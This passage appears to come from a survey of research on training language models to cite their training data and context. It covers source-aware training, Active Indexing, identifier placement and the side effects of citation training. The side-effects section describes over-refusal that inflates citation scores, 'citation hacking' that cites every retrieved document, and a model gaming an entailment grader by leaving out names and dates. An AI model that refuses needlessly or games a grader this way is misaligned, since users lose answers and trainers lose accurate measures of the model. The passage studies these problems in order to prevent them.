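These methods train a model to cite text in its context. A model can also learn to cite documents from its training data if the trainers attach an identifier to each one. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using 100,000 short documents about invented people. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the documents and their identifiers, then trained it to answer questions with citations to half of the documents. They tested it on the other half.

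The identifier's placement made a large difference. Placing it once, at the beginning or end of a document, worked poorly, probably because the model tied it to the whole document and not to each fact. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, but this increased the training text by about 80%. An alternative that added less text was to put the identifier at the end and have the model recite the rest of the document before citing it.

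An early problem in this work was that the training setup itself caused source confusion. To save computing time, trainers usually pack several documents into one long sequence. When the model could attend across documents in the same sequence, it linked identifiers to facts from neighboring documents and its citations became much worse, so the researchers had to block attention between documents.

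In all but one experiment, each fact appeared in exactly one document, and Khalifa and colleagues left facts with several sources to future work. In the exception, they copied facts into other documents, and the model answered more questions correctly but didn't cite any better. Rearranging the sentences within each document did improve its citations. Repeating a fact across documents seems to help the model remember the fact but not its source, although the scoring may have counted a citation to another copy as wrong.

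Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from invented biographies to Wikipedia articles, web pages and research papers, along with a set of fictional documents that the model couldn't have seen before. They used titles as identifiers and allowed the model to cite only titles that existed. Their method, Active Indexing, adds two kinds of practice text, both written by other models:

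- Questions that name a document and ask about its contents, which train the model to go from a source to its facts.
- Questions that combine several documents, with a title after each claim in the answer, which train it to go from a fact to its source.

The table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5-7B, which answered without searching. In the first two rows, a citation counted as correct if it passed an entailment check. In the other two, the model had to name the one listed document.

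| Documents | Title at the end of the text | Active Indexing |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Research papers | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Fictional documents | 2.4% | 24.4% |

More practice text helped further, and the gains had not leveled off at 16 times the length of the original documents. Just repeating the documents didn't help. In a separate experiment on the fictional documents, extra repetition raised the share the model could name when given their full text from 27.0% to 74.6%, but the share it could name when given its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Recognizing a document is evidently much easier than identifying which document an answer came from. Active Indexing raised the share named from the model's own answer to 54.2%.

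Before training, Huang and colleagues had a language model merge near-duplicates and rename documents that shared a title, so that every identifier was unique. This makes the task well defined, but it means the results don't show that a model can learn to tell versions of a document apart. If the merging treated a draft of SB 53 and the signed law as one document, for example, the trained model could not learn which of them set the $10 million fine.

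Some overlap remained after the merging. In 7% of cases on the fictional documents, the best model cited a document that supported its answer but wasn't the listed source. Such citations may serve a reader well or credit the wrong source, depending on the question. Other errors came from titles alone. Asked when Copenhagen's basketball season ended in 2023, the model gave the right date but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which doesn't contain the date. The listed source was an article on intramural sports in the city.

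Trainers could keep the versions separate and put the version or date in each identifier, but models might find these identifiers hard to learn. Huang and colleagues compared kinds of identifier in a smaller model, which picked the right title for 53.3% of documents but the right number for only 2.0%, even though similar documents had similar numbers. Two versions of a law would have the same words in their titles, so the model would have to tell them apart by the digits.

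### Side effects

Citing too much is the best-documented side effect. The citations that SelfCite selected were slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained directly on them learned to prefer longer citations. On one set of questions, its average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and its F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected answers, so that length no longer distinguished the preferred answers. F1 then rose to 71.5. The problem returned when they trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, with citations averaging 195.2 tokens and F1 dropping to 64.4.

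Other methods penalize extra citations in the reward. *RSAT* (2026), which trains small models to cite cells in a table, gives a weight of 0.5 to an entailment check and 0.2 to a term that discourages citing too many cells. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) has a judge lower the reward for irrelevant citations, to stop what it calls "citation hacking", in which an agent cites every document it retrieved. A penalty for irrelevance would probably miss near-duplicates, since SB 53, for example, is relevant to a sentence about CalCompute. A penalty on the number of citations would apply, but it would also discourage citing a second, independent source.

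Training can also make a model refuse too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value in between for declining. A model that is right with probability *p* should then answer only if *p* exceeds that value. The value would have to be above 0.5 to stop the model guessing between two indistinguishable versions, but the model would then also decline other questions it had a 50% chance of getting right. Refusals can also make citation scores look better if the model skips the questions whose answers are hardest to cite. In Khan and Bhuyan's comparison, one of the search agents declined 52% of the questions in one set, while the model it came from declined 37%. They suspect the agent would normally have searched again, so its higher rate may reflect the test more than the training.

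Learning to satisfy an automatic grader is harder to detect. An entailment check can reject names and dates that the cited passage lacks, so a model rewarded by one could learn to omit them. Its scores would improve because it would avoid naming the wrong version, but its attributions would become less useful. Giving the grader each passage's title, date and legal status would remove part of that incentive. Trainers would also have to require the answer to name the version, and compare that version with a source they already know to be right.
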